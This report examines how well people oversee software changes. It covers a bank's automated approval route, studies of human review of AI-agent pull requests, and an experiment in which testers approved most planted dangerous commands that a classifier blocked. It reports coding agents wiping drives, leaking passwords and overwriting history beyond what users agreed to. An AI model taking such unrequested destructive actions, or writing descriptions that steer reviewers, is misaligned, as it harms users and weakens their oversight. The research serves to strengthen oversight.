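The bank had over 15,000 people in technology and made about 175,000 changes in 2021. One engineer documented that getting a single line of code into production took 81 steps of paperwork, up to seven or eight approvers, and four hours of effort spread over two working days. On average, a finished change waited three and a half days for approval and then went live within half a day.

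The new process works as follows:

1. Members of the team approve the requirements and review each other's code. This preserves separation of duties, which Paul says needs one other person, not five.
2. The pipeline tests the change and keeps the results as evidence, so nobody has to sign a statement that the tests passed.
3. Software calculates a risk score from facts such as the size of the change, whether its deployment is automated, how critical the system is, and how often earlier changes to that system caused incidents.
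4. If the score is below a threshold, the system approves the change. If it is above, the change goes to human approvers.

To set the weights, Paul's team applied its draft rules to past changes. They dropped irrelevant factors and gave more weight to those that correlated strongly with incidents. A senior colleague objected that developers could game the score. Paul replied that this was the point, because developers would lower their scores by making the system less risky. That is true only if the score measures the right things. Splitting a change into two smaller ones, for example, might reduce the risk, or it might lower the scores without reducing the risk.

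In a six-month pilot in 2021, teams made 1,500 changes to 58 systems this way, and none caused an incident. At the bank's average rate of about 1.5%, 22 or 23 would have. The difference is too large to be luck, but selection could account for much of it, since only changes that scored as low-risk qualified. The fair comparison is with the incident rate for similar low-risk changes that went through the old process. The bank had scored its past changes, so it could presumably have calculated that rate, but Paul doesn't give it.

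Even so, the pilot is useful evidence about the old approvals. It had no incidents in 1,500 changes, so the true incident rate was probably below about 0.2%. Once these changes had peer review, automated tests and a low score, senior approvers had very little left to catch. The pilot also saved considerable time. On one compliance system, where a change used to take two weeks, the team had a reviewed correction in production 45 minutes after someone found a fault.

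The pilot provides no evidence on whether people judge risky changes well. Paul expected approvers to do better once they no longer had to review routine changes, but he reported no results for this, and the bank had left reform of the ordinary process for later. By his 2022 talk, about 10% of software changes took the automated route, and he hoped for 40% the following year. The only human checks left for those changes are the team's own approvals of the requirements and the code. The FCA was also wary of relying on such checks, and listed both peer review and manual testing as prone to human error.

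## How carefully do people review code that an AI wrote?

Arrangements like Morgan Stanley's automated route depend heavily on code review. Most of the evidence on how people review AI-written code comes from public projects on GitHub, where anyone can read the pull requests, comments and review decisions. These records show whether a person responded to a change, but not whether that person would have noticed a fault in it.

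### Who reviews the agents' pull requests?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev, a public dataset that identifies which pull requests came from AI agents. It covers agents' pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Of the 33,596 pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI tools, and 15.9% had a review from at least one person.

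Some projects review very little of anything, so these figures don't show that people neglect AI-written code in particular. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects:

| Review on record | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only by AI tools | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By AI tools and at least one person | 24.4% | 14.3% |
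| Only by people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and about 31% of the human-written ones. In the projects outside this comparison, they took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. How often people review code therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an AI wrote the code.

Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so they couldn't distinguish a maintainer who read every line and approved without commenting from one who merged the change unread. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

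The comments differed more than the coverage did. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues call this "steering" and separate it from direct review, but the distinction is imprecise. A reviewer who spots a rounding error and tells Copilot to fix it has caught a fault, but the comment counts as steering because it combines an agent's name with a command. Direct review, in turn, includes comments like "thanks". A high share of steering shows that people work differently with agents, but it doesn't show that they read the code less carefully.

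The amount of review also depends on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports an average of 3.6 human reviews for each pull request from Copilot, while those from Devin and Codex typically got one or two quick reviews. An average for AI-written code therefore depends partly on which agents were in the sample.

### Do reviewers relax as they gain experience?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used the same dataset to follow individual reviewers. They chose 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, and who produced 11,429 reviews between them over about seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

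| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

An inline comment is a comment on a particular line of code. The approval rates are low because many reviews contain only comments, and a pull request may collect several such reviews before anyone approves it. Approval is therefore far from universal even in the last tenth.

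Comparing the two extremes also exaggerates the change for a typical reviewer. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time the request spent waiting, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers took more care. Yu and colleagues, who did not measure reading time directly, think that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading.

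### How coverage can rise while scrutiny falls

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull request histories of projects in another public collection, Agents in the Wild. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human-written pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues say that this trend is the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, and that studies disagree on whether human oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

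Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues studied only human reviews, so their data exclude changes that nobody reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues counted how many changes got a human review, however brief. The study periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, around when the unreviewed share in Agarwal and colleagues' data was still high.

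If bad changes are as likely to get a review as good ones, then

share of all bad changes caught = share of changes reviewed × catch rate among reviewed changes.

Suppose the share of changes reviewed rises from 50% to 86%, roughly as in Agarwal and colleagues' data, and that reviewers at first catch 40% of the bad changes they see, or 20% of all bad changes. If their catch rate falls to 30% as coverage rises, they catch 26% of all bad changes. If it falls to 20%, they catch only 17%. The added coverage makes up for less careful review unless the catch rate falls by more than about two fifths.

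More recent figures suggest that how much code is reviewed can change independently of how carefully it is reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, up to June 2026. About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use were reviewed by someone other than the author, much the same as in early 2024. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it.

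By June 2026, however, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled, so as a rough estimate, reviewers were writing about as many comments in total as before.

The decline in the "others" group may also involve AI. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when it left a trace, and they call their figure, 17% of pull requests, a minimum. Fewer comments per line don't prove that reviewers paid less attention, since AI-written changes might contain more routine code that needs no comment.

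Review coverage fell in some cases. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% later, although the decline was smaller in projects that were active throughout.

### Whose review counts as independent?

Ana, the developer who asks Copilot to write the code for the shop's new delivery charge, may be the only person who examines the result. Under GitHub's approval rules, she counts as an author, but researchers have to decide whether to count her as a reviewer. That choice matters a great deal in Agarwal and colleagues' data, where the person who had called on the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the author was the only one to examine 21.5% of the human-written ones.

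Comparisons of how often agent and human code gets independent review can reverse depending on whether the person who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer or an author. Suppose that out of 100 agent pull requests, an uninvolved colleague reviews 45, only the person who instructed the agent reviews 40, and nobody reviews the other 15. Out of 100 human-written pull requests, a colleague reviews 65. The agents' code then has a higher rate of independent review than the human code (85% against 65%) if the people instructing the agents count as independent reviewers, but a lower one (45%) if they count as authors. Agarwal and colleagues found that their comparison reversed in this way.

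This makes the fall in unreviewed agent code harder to interpret. Any count of changes that no human reviewed can fall because more people check their own agents' output. These checks have some value, since Ana didn't write the code and may be reading it for the first time, but they don't meet the independence condition for a binding sign-off.

### Habituation or justified trust?

Yu and colleagues think approvals most likely rose because of habituation, meaning reviewers inspected less closely after many good experiences. But all four agents with enough reviewers to study individually received updates during 2025, so the code may have improved and reviewers may have been right to approve more. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and accept that they can't rule this out.

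Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of about −0.56). The paper relies partly on this decline in comments, arguing that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of comments depends on what a reviewer finds as well as on how hard the reviewer looks. If agents make fewer mistakes, an equally careful reviewer will approve more and comment less.

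Yu and colleagues also compared approval rates for agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By July, the rate for agents had risen to 41.7%, while the rate for people had fallen to 29.1% in June, the last month with plenty of data. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient in general. They may have become more lenient towards agents, but the agents' work may also have improved.

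Yu and colleagues' best argument for habituation comes from a statistical model of 343 reviewers that included both the date and each reviewer's experience. If better agents were the cause, approvals should rise with the date, however many reviews a person had done. The researchers found that approvals depended on experience but hardly on the date. However, a reviewer's experience always increases with the date, so the model has little information for separating their effects.

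Experience could also improve the code itself, because people who work with an agent learn which tasks suit it and how to word a request. If they also review the results, the pull requests they see will improve with practice, and this would show up as an effect of experience. Yu and colleagues found no fall in the typical size of pull requests, but a well-specified change isn't necessarily shorter than a badly specified one.

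In September 2026, two members of the team and a new co-author published a follow-up using the same reviews, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026). It confirmed the rise in approvals but described it as small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers then examined the wording of 10,104 inline comments, expecting signs of lower effort. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for something. None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. Average comment length hardly changed either, at 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

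Reviewers thus wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as specific as before. This fits better with reviewers commenting on fewer things than with reviewers approving changes without reading them. They may have found fewer faults, or they may have skipped some changes and read others properly. A more sensitive analysis found that each reviewer's comments had drifted over time, but in a different direction for each person, and such a change in style isn't evidence of less care.

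Some evidence suggests that trust in AI-written code is justified. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human-written ones from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human-written ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Projects also merged a fairly stable share of agents' pull requests over time, which suggests that neither the quality of the agents' work nor the reviewers' standards changed dramatically.

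*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar impression from an earlier sample of 567 pull requests that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of human-written ones from the same developers. Of the accepted pull requests, 54.9% needed no revision, close to the 58.5% for human-written ones. The rejections had more to do with the project's circumstances, such as a preference for another solution, than with faults in the code.

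Both explanations are probably partly right, and a reviewer who trusts an agent for good reasons may still catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 agent changes are bad and reviewers catch half of them, so 50 get through. The agent then improves until 50 are bad, but reviewers relax and catch a fifth of those, so 40 get through. Customers are better off and the reviewers' trust looks justified, but reviewers now catch only 10 bad changes instead of 50.

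In this example, the rate of defects after merging falls while the catch rate collapses. This is a limit of the test recommended in the follow-up, where Yu, Liu and Zhang say that the defect rate after merging would be the cleanest way to settle whether agents had improved. To find out whether reviewers still notice faults, researchers need to know which of the incoming changes were bad.

### What have experiments with known faults measured?

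Researchers can measure how carefully people review AI-written code by planting faults in it and counting how many the reviewers catch. They already test AI reviewers this way. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted faults in AI-written code, given it to professional human reviewers and reported their catch rate, although several came close.

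In the largest experiment, run at Microsoft in October and November 2025, 447 of the company's engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*). Each piece came with a randomly assigned note on whether its author had used AI. The notes had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. But they rated the same code lower when its supposed author was junior.

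Butler and colleagues studied bias, so they didn't report how many bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the experiment the researchers began requiring at least one. This is worrying, but the engineers knew the code would never run, and their only material reward was entry in a prize draw. Some may also have missed the note about AI, which was a single sentence in the change description.

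The data could probably show whether the label changes how many bugs people catch. An experiment needs roughly 400 planted faults under each label to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%. The engineers completed 1,341 reviews of code with bugs, about half of them with the AI note, and someone could check their comments against the list of bugs. This wouldn't show whether people miss more of the mistakes that an AI makes, because the three buggy pieces of code came from code-review experiments that predate today's agents.

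In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to judge thoroughness, stayed about the same. The researchers chose not to score how many faults participants found, and told them so in advance.

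People who are less used to AI may react to the label differently from Microsoft's engineers. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes an experiment in which 111 students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. Participants tended to abandon a fix they had already chosen if they learned that an AI wrote it, regardless of its technical merit. This distrust wouldn't necessarily raise the catch rate, since rejecting code because of its origin also means rejecting good code.

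Two other experiments are less relevant to professional code review. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 developers wrote software with an AI assistant, and only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. The developers weren't reviewing a colleague's pull request, and 14 people are too few for a reliable rate. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) covers 2,636 sessions in which students worked with AI-written code, some of it with planted bugs. The students received feedback along with the faulty code, so the exercise tested how they repaired bugs more than whether they could notice them without help.

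Careful reviewers can find serious faults that automated tests miss. The most realistic test of human judgement, reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used real patches without planted faults. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of well-known projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from an AI. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions, the maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that had passed automated tests. Some objections were about style, but others were that a patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

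However, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. If all 47 were good, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third. The share of AI patches they rejected therefore doesn't measure how often they catch bad ones. Conditions were also unusually favourable to careful review, because the maintainers were paid by the hour and got a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

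### From public projects to companies

The share of unreviewed changes in public projects is a poor guide to the share in companies. A public project may have a single maintainer and nobody else to review changes, whereas a company can require a colleague's approval. That requirement would remove most of the unreviewed changes from the record, but it may lead to more careless approvals than optional review does, because a busy colleague can't leave the review to someone else.

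Rejecting a change also has different consequences in a company than in a public project. The maintainer of a public project can turn away a stranger's pull request and never hear from the stranger again. A reviewer in a company may be holding up a teammate with a deadline, and will need that teammate's approval next week. But company reviewers are paid for their time, may know more about the purpose of the change, and may have to deal with the outage if it fails.

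The strain from growing volume is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how much code each reviewer receives rather than on who owns the project. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI developers' public projects. Many of the people in the data presumably work for those developers, and comments per line fell by more than half.

Figures from inside companies are scarce and come mostly from vendors. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. As teams moved from low to high AI use, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%. Osmani attributes the unreviewed merges to reviewers being unable to keep up, rather than to any decision to stop reviewing.

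This contrasts with the growing coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found in public projects. But a rise of 31.3% could mean from 5% of changes to under 7%, or from 40% to more than 52%. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from other teams in many ways.

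## Why do people approve almost every prompt?

Besides reviewing finished pull requests, developers may have to approve individual commands and file edits while a coding agent is working. Each request, called a permission prompt, pauses the agent until the user answers. Users approve nearly all of them. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published an experiment that measured how many dangerous commands people approved.

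### What triggers a prompt, and what "always allow" does

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. It doesn't ask before reading files or running simple read-only commands, such as listing a folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that three, including Codex and Cursor, can edit anything in the project without asking.

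Suppose Ana has Claude Code working on the shop's delivery charge, and it is about to run the tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. In the example that Anthropic gives, the user has four options:

- Yes.
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`.
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user.
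- No. Ana can add a reason, and the agent then carries on with that in mind.

When a user picks the second option for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every future session in that repository. For a file edit, the permission ends with the session. A saved rule matches only the text of a command. `npm test` runs whichever test script the project contains at the time, so Ana's one approval also covers later versions of the script that she hasn't seen. Users can write much broader rules by hand. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing everything after `devbox run`, which runs other commands, would also allow a command that deletes the current folder.

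Broad rules that let commands run without a prompt are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Rules allowing any shell command were set by 5%, and another 43% allowed any program run by an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete or upload files. It is unclear whether those two percentages are of all users or only of users with rules. 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which skips almost all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

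These users can bypass the sign-off, so it fails the first condition for being binding, no matter how carefully they read the remaining prompts.

Most new sessions no longer work this way. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans from August 14, 2026, and recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on every plan. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. Users can still choose Manual mode, and the approval figures below cover people who answered prompts themselves.

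### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. An approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands people miss, so Anthropic planted some to find out.

The study used 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed.

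The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
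| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using testers as a second line of defence behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (bottom-left cells). They would have refused about 16 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general.

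Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

People refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary use, so a refusal rate of 5% is close to what they would achieve without reading. Youden's J is zero for anyone who refuses at random. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same 3% rate, their J was about 0.11 overall and about 0.02 late in a session.

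### How much weight can the experiment bear?

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed the comparison and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Its article gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so "clearly dangerous" could mean a command that wipes a disk or one that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous.

The testers also had little reason to be careful. The code wasn't theirs, a mistake couldn't hurt them, and some may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. An engineer connected to the company's live database would probably refuse more than 13.6%, though it is harder to say how much more. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

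A planted command may be unusually easy for a classifier to catch, because it is unrelated to the user's request. Real agents more often go wrong by overdoing a legitimate task. In its earlier article, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted inside the company, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. The set is small. It includes actions that an employee had refused, so people sometimes stop actions that the classifier would allow.

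A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the false-alarm rate matters too. Anthropic doesn't report one for the experiment, but the earlier article gives a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. That is low enough to rule out indiscriminate blocking as the explanation for the 89%.

Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. An AI model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and because the percentages also depend on what gets flagged in each mode.

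Even generous allowances for all this can't easily account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%. If real engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that a classifier is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still let 11% of the harmful actions through.

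Anthropic still recommends that people personally review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to production systems. The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to such reviews, because the experiment measured people answering a stream of mostly routine requests. Someone who approves three commands during a planned database migration, and knows what each should look like, is doing a different task. The experiment didn't measure a catch rate for that task, so the advice is reasonable but untested.

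Developers do report adjusting their attention in this way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Of those, 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request would write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. In general, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported and come from volunteers. Anthropic's result is a reason to doubt that people who say they read prompts carefully always read them closely enough to catch a problem.

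### Habituation, automation bias and rare targets

Psychologists had studied inattentive approval long before coding agents existed. Three of the effects they found probably contribute here, and they have different causes.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, repeatedly showed people computer security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply on the second viewing of a warning and fell further with later ones. It dropped less when the warning changed its appearance each time. People may stop properly seeing a familiar warning well before they decide to ignore it.

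Permission prompts look alike and arrive in large numbers, so people should become habituated to them quickly. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about prompts over time, and one interviewee had stopped caring because the requests were so similar. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up a larger share of those still answering after 50, which could account for part of the fall.

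Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They may have brought the habit from other software, or there may be another cause.

One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

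A permission prompt resembles the second situation. The agent has already chosen the command, so the request works as a recommendation, and the agent also wrote the description above it. If the description reads "Run the test suite", a busy user may judge that and skip the command. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and descriptions before its classifier sees the command, so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. A human reviewer gets no such protection, but designers can change the prompt's wording. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on rules set in advance, used prompts worded to describe each action without recommending approval.

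The third effect is that people miss things they rarely encounter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything give up the search sooner, so the volunteers missed more tools even though the tools were no harder to see.

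In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who had already answered 50 prompts met one dangerous command among more than 50 requests, or less than 2%. The proportion is presumably much lower in everyday work. The comparison is imperfect because a volunteer can recognise a hammer at a glance, while a reviewer has to work out what a command would do. This extra effort probably makes it more tempting to stop early.

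Anthropic's results can't separate habituation from the rare-target effect, because a long run of harmless prompts both makes the prompt familiar and teaches people that danger is rare. The difference matters when choosing a fix, because varying the look of a prompt might slow habituation but would leave dangerous commands just as rare. Sending people only the riskiest requests would reduce repetition and make danger more common among the requests they see. It would also take less of reviewers' time, which is limited even for someone immune to all three effects.

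Some inattention is sensible. If nearly every command is harmless and the agent works in a sealed-off copy of the project, reading each prompt takes more effort than it saves. Several people interviewed by Salerno and colleagues paid less attention in such environments for this reason. One complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But a habit formed on harmless requests may carry over to a session connected to live systems, where the prompt looks the same.

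### Prompts show the command and not its effects

An attentive reviewer may still be unable to tell what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing people's files. Some agents wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. The researchers judged that the user's review, or its absence, contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and some cases fell into both groups.

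The basic problem is that a prompt shows a command, while the user needs to know which files it will read, change or delete. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Codex. A user asks it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file outside the project. The prompt shows a small script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches the file for both words. The user has to decode three commands to learn that only one word will change. The prompt also has an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that makes the replacement. Because `sed -i` is a general tool for editing files in place, someone who accepts that option to get past one harmless edit also approves many other possible edits.

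Short commands can be worse, because they look routine. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever setup.py contains. `cargo build` compiles a Rust project, but if the project depends on a malicious package, the build can also read the user's private login key and change their system settings. Nothing in the prompt would reveal this, so Ana could read it as carefully as she liked and still reasonably approve it on the evidence she had.

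The 290 reports can't show how often this happens. People report disasters but not the thousands of commands that worked, and an AI agent did much of the labelling, with the researchers checking its work. In the reports, the user is also at fault less often than other parts of the system. The model's errors contributed to 168 cases, and failures in the software around it to 218. But the examples show that a reviewer who sees only the prompt can't catch some bad commands, even with a more prominent warning.

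This also complicates the three psychological explanations. People who try to read prompts but can't predict the result from them have less reason to read the next one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts push users towards approving everything. Their evidence fits, although accident reports can't show why each user stopped reading.

### Why do people reject more plans?

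Claude Code can also draw up a plan before it changes any code. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more. This may be because a plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Ana knows how delivery charges should work, so she can judge a plan to change them more easily than a line of shell script.

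The two rejection rates measure different things, though. When Claude Code presents a plan, the only way to decline it is to choose "No, keep planning", which lets the user say what to change. A user might choose it to change a file name in a plan they otherwise like, or because they noticed that the plan would delete customer records. A large share of the 39% may therefore be ordinary editing, like review comments on a pull request.

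Evidence from finished work suggests that developers often correct agents when judging whether they got what they wanted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its output in 50.2% of turns (one instruction and the agent's response). They interrupted in only about 4.5% of turns, and mostly waited until the agent had finished before correcting it or reporting a failure. An AI model classified the messages, and these developers may not be typical, but 50.2% is still far higher than 3%.

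The same people who click through permission prompts may therefore be demanding about results. A permission prompt requires users to judge whether a command is safe, which they often can't tell and seldom have reason to doubt. But they usually have an opinion about whether a plan or a finished piece of code is what they had in mind.

Preference and safety sometimes overlap. If an agent plans to replace the shop's whole pricing system when Ana asked only for a new delivery charge, she may reject the plan because it isn't what she wanted, and so prevent an outage she hadn't considered. But she could miss a dangerous step that serves her goal, such as testing the new charge on real customer accounts, in a plan she otherwise likes. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts but not in plans, so we can't determine from the 39% how many dangerous plans people would catch.

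## How many approvals can one person judge well?

A reviewer who spends a whole eight-hour day on approvals can give 48 changes ten minutes each, or 200 changes 2.4 minutes each. Few people have the whole day, because most reviewers also write code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, which is enough for 36 to 60 changes at ten minutes each, or about 7 to 12 a day.

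Reviewers can sometimes catch more bad changes by spending less time on each one. Suppose Ben, who reviews code for the online shop, has 200 changes waiting, 8 of them bad, and catches half of the bad changes that he studies for ten minutes. In eight hours he can study 48 changes picked at random, which will include about two bad ones, and he will catch about one. Skimming all 200 in the same time works better if he can catch more than 12% of the bad changes in 2.4 minutes each (48/200 × 50%). He probably can if the typical fault is a password left in the code. But if the fault is a delivery charge that goes wrong only when a customer returns part of an order, he may need most of the ten minutes just to understand the change. Skimming therefore works best for obvious faults, which automated checks are also likely to find.

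### How much has the queue grown?

The most detailed measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 changed lines.

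These two increases multiply. Suppose a reviewer used to get ten 35-line changes a day and spent ten minutes on each, or 100 minutes in total. Twenty 61-line changes at the same pace per line would take almost six hours.

Reviewers seem to have handled most of the increase by approving without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Each person seems to have managed a fixed number of careful reviews and clicked through the rest, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading, and AI reviewers may already have made the comments a person would have made. Three commented reviews a month take up only a small part of anyone's working time, so something other than time must have limited them.

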